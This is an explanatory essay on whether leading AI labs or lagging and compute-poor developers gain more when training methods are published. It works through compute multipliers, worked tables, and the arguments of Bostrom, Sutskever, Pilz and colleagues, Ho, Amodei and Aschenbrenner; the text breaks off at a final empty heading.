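# Who gains when AI methods are published: leading labs, or lagging and compute-poor developers

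## What counts as publishing a method, and what counts as gaining from it

Developers train an artificial intelligence (AI) model by running a program that processes a large body of text, code or images. The program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, to improve the model's outputs. Most of this work is arithmetic, so researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training methods determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and companies and universities have published many of them in papers that anyone can read.

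Few developers have the computing power to use a published method as fully as the largest ones can, so people disagree about who benefits from publication. Some think the leading labs do, because they have the most compute to apply a new method to. Others think the followers do, including Chinese developers and those that release their models' weights, because they don't have to discover the methods themselves. A third view is that published methods matter less than data, the outputs of rivals' models and the movement of staff. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a fair amount of it comes from people meaning different things by "publishing" and "gaining".

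### What a paper contains and what it leaves out

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study of how language models came to need less compute to train, defines a training algorithm broadly. The definition includes the architecture, which is the layout of the model's calculations. The Transformer, the architecture underlying most current language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. The definition also includes the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch of examples, and the recipe, which covers how large each adjustment should be, how that size changes over the run, and how to split a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. All of this can be written down in equations, a page of pseudocode and a table of settings.

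Data seldom gets the same treatment. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose and found that they disclosed least about training data, training compute and what happens to a model after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from rewritten indicators and the addition of new companies. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), averaged 30. The index also covers topics other than training methods, such as usage policies, so a company with a low score may still publish methods. But a company can evidently release a model without explaining how it made it.

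Tuning is harder to see from outside. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had described an algorithm called GRPO for teaching models to reason. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong implemented GRPO, and their model scored 30 points on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students (*DAPO*, 2025). DeepSeek had reported 47 points from the same starting model.

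The team then looked for what was wrong. Training punished any answer that ran past the length limit, even when its reasoning was sound, and ignoring those answers raised the score to 36. The model also learned nothing from questions it always got right or always got wrong, because none of its answers was better than the rest. Replacing those questions with useful ones was the last in a series of fixes and raised the score from 42 to 50. The final system beat DeepSeek's result in half the training steps.

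The ByteDance team suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its report. They may be right, but the experiment can't confirm it, because DeepSeek might have reached 47 by other means. It does show that a well-equipped team could follow the published algorithm and still score 17 points lower. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes reinforcement learning methods of this kind as fragile and in need of very careful tuning, and treats keeping a large run stable as a separate engineering problem. The missing know-how did not stay private for long, because the ByteDance team released its fixes, code and data.

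A method counts as published when its description is open enough for others to reimplement it. GRPO passes that test despite the 17 points. More generally, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness has many dimensions and that each comes in degrees. Timing is one of them. Google DeepMind has introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers, according to Fortune (2026), citing a Financial Times report of April 2025. Readers of a paper published six months late can still learn how the method works, but its inventor has already had six months' use of it.

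### Other ways for knowledge to spread

Developers can gain from other labs' work in several ways besides reading papers. They can download released weights and build on them, as the ByteDance team did with Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had paid to train. They can also train their own models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation.

Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers. Of the staff who left Google DeepMind in a recent 12-month period, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from the firm Zeki that Fortune reported. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the Transformer, left for OpenAI, and two days later the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced a move to Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) said such researchers are valuable for things that papers and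 code do not contain, such as judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments. Hiring them is expensive, and the three companies that took 60% of DeepMind's leavers are all well funded.

Leaks are harder to assess, because a method exposed in a breach may not reach a rival. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had confirmed a security breach. The attack put personal data and the labs' training methods at risk, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations.

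The least obvious way a lab helps other developers is by showing that something works. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traced how other developers came to build models like GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. Across nine case studies, it ranked publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the biggest accelerator, ahead of donated compute and open-source training tools. Google's labs and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power. On this account, they lacked the insight that such models would be so useful and that the benefits of making them larger were so predictable. The ranking is one researcher's judgement of a few cases. If it is right, a lab that hides its method but shows what its product can do still helps other developers.

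The same study estimates that if the papers on GPT-3 and on the scaling laws behind it had never appeared, another developer would have needed about six months to discover either, with a 90% interval from one month to 18. A paper can't save a follower more time than the follower would have needed to find the method unaided.

### Lagging developers and poor ones

The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date, and a lagging developer's models are behind it. A compute-poor developer has much less computing power than the leading labs, often a tenth or less. The two conditions often go together but need not. DeepMind had plenty of computing power but took seven months after the GPT-3 paper to produce a better model. Meta took about two years to publish the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3.

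Four groups recur in the debate. The leading US labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Large firms such as Meta, Amazon and xAI have their own data centres but weaker models. Chinese and open-weight developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which is far larger than many of the others. Academics and small firms are compute-poor almost by definition. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, no university, very small company or independent group had built a comparable model alone, as far as anyone publicly knew.

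The tacit skill that papers leave out is also worth most to developers with little compute, because they can least afford to learn it by trial and error. By the same study's estimate, replicating GPT-3 in 2022 on a total compute budget of about $2 million would have taken talent and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had. With about $10 million, a developer could have afforded failed runs and wasted machine time, and about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training large language models would have been enough.

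### Measuring the gain

To compare methods, researchers convert their benefits into compute, using a procedure described in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). They train a model without the method, using an amount of compute C, and measure how much better a model performs with the method and the same C. Then they estimate the compute, C′, needed to reach that better performance without the method. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain, or compute multiplier. If matching the improved model without the method takes five times the compute, the multiplier is 5.

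*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines the same relation starting from the old method's compute. If the old method uses C operations, the new method achieves the same result with C/f(C) operations. The multiplier f(C) can vary with C, so the definition also covers scale-dependent methods, whose multiplier changes with the amount of compute.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the multipliers of the methods in use. Epoch AI, a research group, illustrates this with a curve of capability against compute. A better method shifts the curve, so a developer can reach the same capability with less compute or a higher capability with the same compute. More developers can then reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets better performance from the compute it has (the performance effect).

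How much a developer gains from a method depends on the task, so a single figure can mislead. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, OpenAI's technique for training a model on human examples and preferences, improved instruction following by as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold, but it brought no gain on many other language benchmarks. Their individual estimates are rough because they took the figures from other people's published results, and they left open how much a developer gains by combining several methods.

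Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 10^25, and somebody finds a method that triples effective compute at both scales. Suppose also that the follower's effective compute grows tenfold a year, so we can convert any gap in effective compute into a lag in months.

| Who has the method | Leader's effective FLOP | Follower's effective FLOP | Ratio | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
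| Nobody | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10 | 12 months |
| The leader only | 3 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 30 | about 18 months |
| Both | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 10 | 12 months |

The follower has clearly gained in absolute capability, because it now trains as if it had three times the compute. Whether publication changed the ratio of effective compute depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the leader would have kept the method to itself, publication cut the ratio from 30 to 10. If a university found the method and would otherwise not have found it, the ratio stays at 10. Two people can therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about who gained, because they have different alternatives in mind.

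The lag in months can also change while the ratio stays the same. Epoch AI's best guess is that better software alone cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. A follower making up a tenfold gap needs more than three years at the twofold rate, but only seven months at the fiftyfold rate. If publication makes everyone's methods improve faster, followers reach a given capability sooner after the leader, even though they remain just as far behind in effective compute.

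Gain can also be measured by who reaches a new capability first. Suppose a capability requires 2 × 10^26 effective FLOP, and neither developer can reach that without the method. Once the method is public, the leader reaches it and the follower does not, though the ratio and the lag between them are unchanged. This may matter little to someone interested in ordinary commercial competition, but it may be the only one of the four yardsticks that matters to someone worried about the first system able to do something dangerous.

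### Bostrom's analysis and Sutskever's email

Bostrom was concerned with who would end up with influence over very advanced AI in the long run if its developers shared their science and code. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. Computing power is fairly widely spread, money can buy it, and governments can control it to some extent. An algorithmic breakthrough in a closed lab is much less predictable and could give one small group a large advantage. So where hardware is the bottleneck, openness favours those who are already rich and powerful.

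Bostrom also saw an effect in the other direction. In a closed world, each developer must make every discovery in-house, which gives large research groups an advantage more than proportional to their size. In an open world, the winner may only have to add one last insight to what has already been published, and a small group has a fair chance of finding it. If the world already has enough hardware and lacks only an idea, openness helps small groups. Bostrom thought it unclear whether hardware or ideas would be the bottleneck, and he did not settle the net effect.

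In the case of GPT-3, compute was the main obstacle for most of the developers that Rethink Priorities looked at, followed by expertise, but Google and DeepMind were held back by the lack of an idea. The main obstacle seems to depend as much on the developer as on the date.

Bostrom was more definite that openness about science and code would tighten a race. If making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after the system is ready, a developer with a long lead can do that work and stay first, but one with close rivals may lose first place by doing it. In the example above, sharing the leader's method narrows the gap from a ratio of 30 to a ratio of 10. The remaining gap is due to hardware, so sharing the method cannot narrow it further.

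Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had worried about hardware a year earlier. On 2 January 2016 he emailed Elon Musk about an article critical of open-sourcing AI. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprinted the email in full from the court record. Sutskever assumed a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities, and assumed that safe AI would be harder to build than unsafe AI. In that case, he feared, publishing everything would make things easy for "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". He therefore thought "it's totally OK to not share the science" as OpenAI came closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange while answering a lawsuit from Musk.

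Suppose a lagging developer has 10^25 FLOP and a private method that multiplies its effective compute by 10. It then equals a leader that has 10^26 FLOP but lacks the method. If the lagging developer publishes, the leader can use the method too and is ten times ahead again. Sutskever's worry is thus that openness helps developers with more compute, whereas the more familiar worry is that it helps small or reckless ones.

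He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly the medium term. Bostrom also noted that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, and that they prefer employers who let them. Zeki's researchers, quoted in Fortune, think DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have made it less attractive to such people. A lab that publishes may therefore offset some of what it loses by sharing its methods, because publishing helps it recruit. None of the four yardsticks measures this gain directly.

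## The view that leading labs gain most

Sutskever was afraid that open science would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. Other researchers have since argued more broadly that a better method helps whoever has the most hardware, scrupulous or not, at least as much as it helps anyone else. The argument began with data. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) considered what would happen if developers needed fewer examples to train a system. They found that small firms could build things they couldn't build before, but that large firms' systems would improve too. Because the large firms might gain more, the change would not necessarily help firms with little data compete with those that have a lot.

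Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, carried the reasoning over to computing power.

### The model

In this model, a developer spends i dollars on training compute. Chips convert the money into b operations, so b = f_h(i), and algorithms convert the operations into performance p, so p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions rise over time, as a dollar buys more operations and each operation yields more performance. Together, these changes can greatly reduce the cost of a given result. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A published training method normally changes only f_a.

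A rise in f_a has both an access effect (the same performance for less money) and a performance effect (more performance for the same money), because it shifts the curve that relates performance to spending. A method that lets a start-up train last year's best model cheaply will therefore usually also let the biggest lab train a model better than this year's best.

Pilz and colleagues then follow three groups over time. Large compute investors try to push the frontier forward, secondary actors spend a good deal without trying to do that, and the compute-poor are academics, individuals and small collaborations. A "Capability X" appears once a model's performance passes a threshold, which nobody can reach at the start. As efficiency improves, the large investors get there first, because everyone is on the same curve and they are furthest along it. Secondary actors follow, and eventually individuals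 do too, but by then the large investors have moved on. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's version for a wider audience, the large investor already has a more dangerous capability Y by the time a small company reaches X.

The earlier example has a leader with 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 10^25. Suppose it also includes a university group with 10^23, that X needs 10^27 effective FLOP, and that all three receive the same tenfold improvements, one after another.

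| Shared tenfold gains so far | Leader's effective FLOP | Follower's effective FLOP | University group's effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^23 |
| 1 | 10^27 (reaches X) | 10^26 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 10^28 | 10^27 (reaches X) | 10^25 |
| 4 | 10^30 | 10^29 | 10^27 (reaches X) |

The first tenfold gain takes the follower to the leader's old level and the leader to 10^27. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress as a whole brings a gain of that size every year. At that rate, the follower would reach X one year after the leader, and the university group three years after. Reaching X through published methods alone would take longer, because the guess also includes better data and improvements that labs don't publish.

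The leader has X to itself for a year, and no other developer gets a comparable advantage. Otherwise the gains are equal, and the leader remains ten times ahead of the follower. Pilz and colleagues therefore conclude that large investors can maintain their advantage as capabilities spread, which is a weaker claim than that leaders gain most.

### When access is unequal

The model holds each developer's spending constant, gives everyone the improvements at once, and lets developers use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions later in the paper. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mainly at the largest firms, and that widens the gap whatever happens to methods. Released weights narrow the gap, because other developers can use them without paying to train them.

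The assumption that matters most for publication is that all developers have equal access to improvements, and Pilz and colleagues think it often fails. Large investors can afford big teams and top researchers, so they tend to find new methods first. They have also become reluctant to share these methods. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. When developers keep advances secret, others get them only through leaks, job moves or independent rediscovery. Some of the largest firms also design their own chips and probably get them earlier and more cheaply than outside customers do.

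But most of that extra advantage comes from not publishing. If OpenAI had described GPT-4's methods in full, followers would have gained ground. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, quote an estimate by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that his company needed about four times the computing power to match others' results, with a factor of two from training and another factor of two from getting less out of its data. A follower with that handicap and a tenth of the leader's compute would have one-fortieth of the leader's effective compute. Learning everything the leader knows would remove the factor of four but leave the factor of ten.

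Heim and Huang also observe that Chinese firms share their methods in detail while companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep significant capabilities private. This suits the leaders well, because they can use both their own methods and the ones others publish. A follower that publishes gives away the one advantage that made up for its lack of hardware. The case that leading labs gain most is therefore much stronger for followers' papers than for leaders' papers.

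### Ho's test

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete by using it more efficiently. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho argues that for compute-poor labs to compete this way, an efficiency gain must help them much more than it helps compute-rich labs. If both sides benefit equally from a trick, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap".

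Compute-poor labs could pass this test by inventing better methods than the leaders do. Ho sees some reason to think they might, because scarcity pushes them to economise and they lose less when a gamble fails, whereas a leader with a far larger training run has reason to stick with a proven recipe. But he thinks the leaders probably have the advantage. They can run more experiments, and they pay better: a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The language models, scaling laws and reasoning methods that mattered most came from Google and OpenAI. Ho grants that those inventions may not have needed a lot of compute, but finds it telling that compute-rich labs made them anyway.

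In Ho's account, copying works little better. A compute-poor lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still have to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders copy too. They read the academic literature, can study followers' open models, and hire from compute-poor labs and universities. Ho also cites an estimate from the economics of innovation that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. He admits that this isn't directly comparable, but the effect doesn't look large enough to make up for having only a tenth of the compute.

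The test must also account for who already had the method, because a shared method leaves the gap unchanged only if neither side had it before. If only one side had it, the whole gain goes to the side that copies it, whether that is the follower, as in the earlier table, or the leader. Ho is surely right that methods flow in both directions, but the two flows cancel out only if they are about the same size.

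Ho judges that compute-poor labs probably can't make up a tenfold disadvantage. He expects only training on the outputs of rivals' models to favour them meaningfully, and he doubts that it is enough. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise finds sustained leadership unlikely without rapidly expanding compute. Ho calls his own evidence "pretty limited" and does not rule out another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models changing his conclusion.

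### Spending the savings on bigger models

So far, the leader's budget has been treated as fixed. After DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models around the start of 2025, many commentators expected cheaper training to make AI companies buy fewer chips, in which case the leaders' stock of hardware would give them less of an advantage. Epoch AI argued soon afterwards that spending was more likely to rise.

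The usual reply to the commentators was the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource sometimes increases total consumption of it. Epoch AI's essay rejects this as a shortcut. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency lowers total use, and no economic law settles the matter for AI. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods, which measures how readily buyers switch to AI when it gets cheaper. As the price of AI falls, its share of spending rises if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. In the textbook case with a constant elasticity of 2, halving the price of AI doubles the ratio of spending on AI to spending on everything else. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same price cut lowers that ratio by about 30%.

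As computing became cheaper, its share of GDP first rose and then fell. Its inflation-adjusted cost dropped more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on it grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, and then the share declined, possibly because people had most of the computers and phones they wanted. Spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold even as algorithms improved quickly. This shows that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, but not that efficiency caused the rise, because investors may have had other reasons to invest. Epoch AI's forecast depends on AI becoming able to replace a great deal of human labour. Epoch AI concedes that if AI had stalled at the level of a good chatbot, the market would become saturated and better algorithms would just make chatbots cheaper to produce.

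Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the reinvestment argument from a lab's point of view in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He describes labs as regularly finding compute multipliers, mostly of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and very occasionally 10x. A smarter model is worth so much, he writes, that companies put the whole gain into training one, "limited only by the company's financial resources". He expected both US and Chinese labs to apply DeepSeek's innovations to multi-billion-dollar models, at least where the US labs had not already found them. DeepSeek had trained V3 on about 2,000 chips. In Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, Heim and Pilz similarly argue that leading labs with clusters of tens of thousands of chips could use DeepSeek's efficiency to go well beyond existing capabilities.

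Reinvestment widens the gap only when the leader can get more money or chips, because a follower has the same reason to reinvest. Amodei thought chips would be the deciding factor. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of them and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. US companies would have the chips, he thought, and export controls would determine whether Chinese companies did. He was arguing for a policy that would also hold back his company's rivals, so his forecast deserves some caution. But he acknowledged that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, perhaps a half to a third of what the major US labs had. That is hardly compute-poor by the standard of a tenth. He also acknowledged that new kinds of training start out cheap. Spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models was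 enough for huge gains, so for a while several companies could make good ones. Amodei expected that period to end quickly as spending grew.

### What equal multipliers can and cannot do

Amodei illustrates the value of scale with a model that costs $1 million to train and solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model that solves 40%, and a $100 million model that solves 60%. If every developer got ten times as much from its training budget, the $1 million developer would go from 20% to 40% and the $10 million developer from 40% to 60%, so both would gain 20 points. Concluding that the larger developer gains more requires an additional premise.

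Leading labs may gain most because a method can multiply effective compute by more at larger scales. If a method is worth a factor of 5 at 10^25 FLOP and 10 at 10^26, publishing it turns a tenfold gap into a twentyfold gap. Ho relies on this when he writes that innovations like the Transformer benefit the compute-rich more. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, most past gains in basic language-model training probably grew with compute. The 2025 Epoch AI essay assumes only that DeepSeek's methods keep working at unprecedented scales, which is enough to encourage bigger runs but does not change the gap.

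Whether a leading lab's advantage appears to last can also depend on how performance is measured. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares a developer whose budget stays at $1,000 with one whose compute investment grows about 3.6-fold a year, while hardware and algorithms improve for both. The gap in loss, a measure of prediction error, widens at first and then closes, because each extra unit of compute reduces the error by less and less. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that performance gaps always vanish in the long run on a measure with a ceiling, such as the share of test questions a model gets right. Without a ceiling, and given reasonably smooth growth, the gaps vanish only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow.

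A single example using their formulas shows both outcomes. Under the best-known scaling law, halving a model's error takes about 90 times the compute, so a tenfold compute advantage means roughly 30% fewer errors. Say the follower makes a mistake on 1% of steps and the leader on 0.70%. If a job fails at the first mistake, and mistakes are independent, the follower has a 50% chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps, and the leader has the same chance of finishing one of about 99 steps. Now suppose both adopt a method that multiplies effective compute by ten.

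| | Follower | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error per step, before | 1.00% | 0.70% | 0.30 points |
| Error per step, after | 0.70% | 0.49% | 0.21 points |
| Longest job at even odds, before | 69 steps | 99 steps | 30 steps |
| Longest job at even odds, after | 99 steps | 141 steps | 42 steps |

The gap in error shrinks and the gap in job length grows, even though the ratio of effective compute stays the same. The figures are only illustrative, because real errors aren't independent and the scaling law describes text prediction. Still, someone who pays for long unsupervised jobs could reasonably say the leader gained more, and someone who checks every step could say the opposite.

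The most common premise for this view is that being first brings large rewards. Pilz and colleagues give trading and law as examples, where a slightly better model can take most of the winnings. Fogelson and colleagues add that the leader can receive such rewards even when the gap in performance has nearly vanished. But Tucker and colleagues had already pointed out that giving everyone the same improvement doesn't affect a pure winner-take-all market, because the ranking stays the same and the leader would have won anyway.

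Publication raises the leader's reward if it creates a prize that did not exist before. Tucker and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which have little value as a mass product until they are good enough, and then a great deal. If a method lifts only one or two developers over such a threshold, Pilz and colleagues expect reduced competition or even a monopoly until others catch up. Amodei's version has much higher stakes. He thinks a temporary lead might become a durable one because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems. Ho treated this as a wildcard in April 2026. He thought AI's help with research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" at the time, but expected that to change within a few years.

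Large firms may also gain more from the same improvement. Tucker and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in user engagement brings in more money for a company with more users. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar point about open models in an April 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that if outsiders worked out how to run Meta's models 10% more efficiently, Meta would save billions or tens of billions of dollars on planned spending of tens of billions to $100 billion or more. A company spending $10 million would save $1 million. The larger saving gives a large firm a good reason to welcome other people's papers, though both companies would save the same share of their budgets.

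The remaining premise is that leaders are better at turning a paper into a working model. Ho relies on it when he cites the leaders' talent and their capacity to test whether an algorithm works at scale. Heim and Huang suspect that even DeepSeek's efficiency gains took a lot of computing power to discover, since the company had run Asia's first cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and could use it for trial and error. If adopting a published method also takes trial and error, a lab with spare chips can test ten ideas and keep the two that work, while a compute-poor lab has to guess which ones to try.

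## The view that lagging developers gain most

A published paper removes much of that guesswork, because its readers learn which two of the ten ideas worked. The lab that wrote it learns nothing from it, since it already knew the results. People who think lagging developers gain most from publication start from the premise that a paper can help only those who don't already know what is in it.

### What a paper adds

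In the running example, the leader has a private method that triples its effective compute. Publishing the method cuts the leader's advantage in effective compute from 30:1 to 10:1, because the follower's effective compute triples while the leader's stays the same.

Pilz and colleagues reach a different answer because their model compares a world that has the method with one that lacks it. A lab deciding whether to publish a finished paper already has the method, so its decision only determines whether everyone else gets it too. The direct gain from publishing therefore goes entirely to the readers.

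A follower loses ground by publishing its own discovery. If it keeps private a method that triples its effective compute, it has 3 × 10^25 effective FLOP and trails the leader by only 3.3 to 1. If it publishes, the leader adopts the method and the ratio returns to 10 to 1. At the tenfold annual growth assumed earlier, the follower's lag doubles from about six months to 12.

| Who has the threefold method before publication | Leader's advantage before | Leader's advantage after |
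|---|---|---|
| The leader only | 30 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| The follower only | 3.3 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| A university that trains no large models | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| The leader and a second follower, which publishes | 30 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

So the effect on the gap depends on which developers lacked the method before it was published. In the last row, the second follower has independently found a method the leader was keeping private. When the second follower publishes it, the leader gains nothing, and the first follower gains as much as if the leader had published. A Chinese lab's paper could belong in the second row or the fourth, depending on what the US labs already knew, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

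Each side does best if it reads the other's work and publishes none of its own. Suppose the leader has 10 times the follower's compute and a private method that makes compute three times as effective. The follower has a private method that makes compute twice as effective, and the two gains multiply when combined. The leader then has a 15 to 1 advantage in effective compute. This falls to 5 to 1 if only the leader publishes, which is less than its advantage in raw compute, and rises to 30 to 1 if only the follower publishes.

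### Skipping the failures

A follower that reads about a discovery also avoids running the experiments that failed. Suppose testing an idea takes 10^23 FLOP. Testing ten ideas to find the two good ones then takes 10^24 FLOP, which is 1% of the leader's compute and 10% of the follower's. A follower that reads the paper and tests only those two uses 2% of its compute and saves 8%. The leader would save less than 1% of its compute by reading someone else's paper.

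This differs from Zuckerberg's example, in which a 10% saving on running costs was the same share of everyone's budget. Skipping experiments helps the smaller developer more, relative to its budget, only if those experiments would have cost both developers about the same. If a leader must test a method in much bigger runs before trusting it with its biggest one, it also saves more when a paper makes those tests unnecessary. Even so, AI researchers have far more ideas than anyone can try, and they tend to ignore an idea until somebody shows good evidence that it works. A follower may gain more from a credible report that a method worked on a large model than from the equations.

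### The Transformer

Google published the Transformer in 2017. OpenAI, then a much smaller organisation, built its GPT series on the architecture and released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to a Washington Post report excerpted in *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* (2023), Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, told staff three months later to hold off sharing their work with the outside world. His department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, and Dean said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers.

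In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford in December 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said Google "for sure messed up" by underinvesting after the Transformer paper. He said the company did not scale up its computing fast enough and was afraid to release a chatbot that might say dumb things, and that "OpenAI ran with it." Search Engine Land quoted his remarks in *Sergey Brin: Google 'messed up' by underinvesting in AI*.

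The case shows that a lagging firm can take a published method and overtake the publisher. It also reveals a weakness in the marginal argument, which assumes that a discoverer already has the full benefit of its method. Google had the Transformer but had not grasped how valuable it was. If Rethink Priorities is right, Google learned this partly from GPT-3, so it too gained something from publishing, though only after a rival had shown it what to do with the method.

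The case doesn't prove that a compute-poor developer would have managed the same, because OpenAI did not stay compute-poor for long. The essay *Do Not Disturb My Circles* cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By these estimates, OpenAI spent about 40% as much as Google, far above the 10% threshold for a compute-poor developer. The same essay puts the cost of OpenAI's later Orion model at more than $500 million. If the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, as Ho believes, OpenAI needed that money to get the full benefit.

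Google patented parts of its invention but got little direct payment for it. The AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla says in Xu (2026), *More Than Half of AI Start-Ups Have Never Published a Research Paper*, that "nobody pays Google for it". AI companies that publish their methods mostly cannot stop others from copying them. In the same article, Nur Ahmed, who studies the AI industry, contrasts them with drug companies, which can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent.

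### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this kind of reasoning to countries in June 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*, he estimated that better algorithms raise compute efficiency about 3.2-fold a year (half an order of magnitude), with other gains on top. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is worth ten times the compute, and a four-year lead a hundred times. He expected American labs to be years ahead, which would make their secrets worth 10 to 100 times the compute if they could keep them. US export controls on chips had perhaps tripled what Chinese labs paid for compute, and leaking a threefold improvement in algorithms would cancel that out.

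He worried more about leaks through spies and party gossip than through papers, because by his account the leading labs had already stopped publishing their advances. But he credited earlier publication with keeping developers close in capability. The basic recipe and many of the efficiency tricks were public, so open models were "pretty good", and a company's rank depended mostly on how much money it had raised. He expected the gaps between labs and between countries to widen once methods were kept secret.

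His precedent was Leo Szilard, the physicist who campaigned in 1939 and 1940 to keep research on nuclear fission secret. In the autumn of 1940, Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite could slow the neutrons in a reactor, and the Americans kept the result secret. German physicists measured impure graphite, got a discouraging result and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much that error set back the German project. Still, Fermi's result is a good example of a finding that can be stated in one sentence and that a rival could use to choose a direction.

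One part of Aschenbrenner's argument fits the opposite view better. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the essay, he expects that China could build more power plants and larger data centres than the United States. If it did, Chinese labs would have more hardware but worse methods than American labs, which is the situation Sutskever feared.

His forecast that open models would fall behind has held up poorly. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which its author wrote partly with AI, marks it wrong because DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only three to six months behind the best proprietary models. One commenter objected that open models were still far behind and that investors evidently believed in the leaders' advantage. The author conceded that the call was closer than "wrong" suggests, but argued that if people can download a nearly equal model months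 later, secrecy delays their access to the capability without preventing it. Another review, *How did Leopold do?* (2026), for which the AI model Claude did most of the analysis, concludes that he did not foresee that China would innovate independently.

The missed prediction counts against the view that the leaders' papers keep followers close. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that frontier labs are disclosing less, even as the leading models have become nearly indistinguishable and open-weight models more competitive than ever. Followers must be getting their methods, or their capabilities, some other way. Anthropic blames distillation and chips obtained through smuggling or evasion, and thinks that stopping both might secure the US a lead of 12 to 24 months. Followers might still be closer if the leaders had kept publishing.

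### What the labs' secrecy tells us

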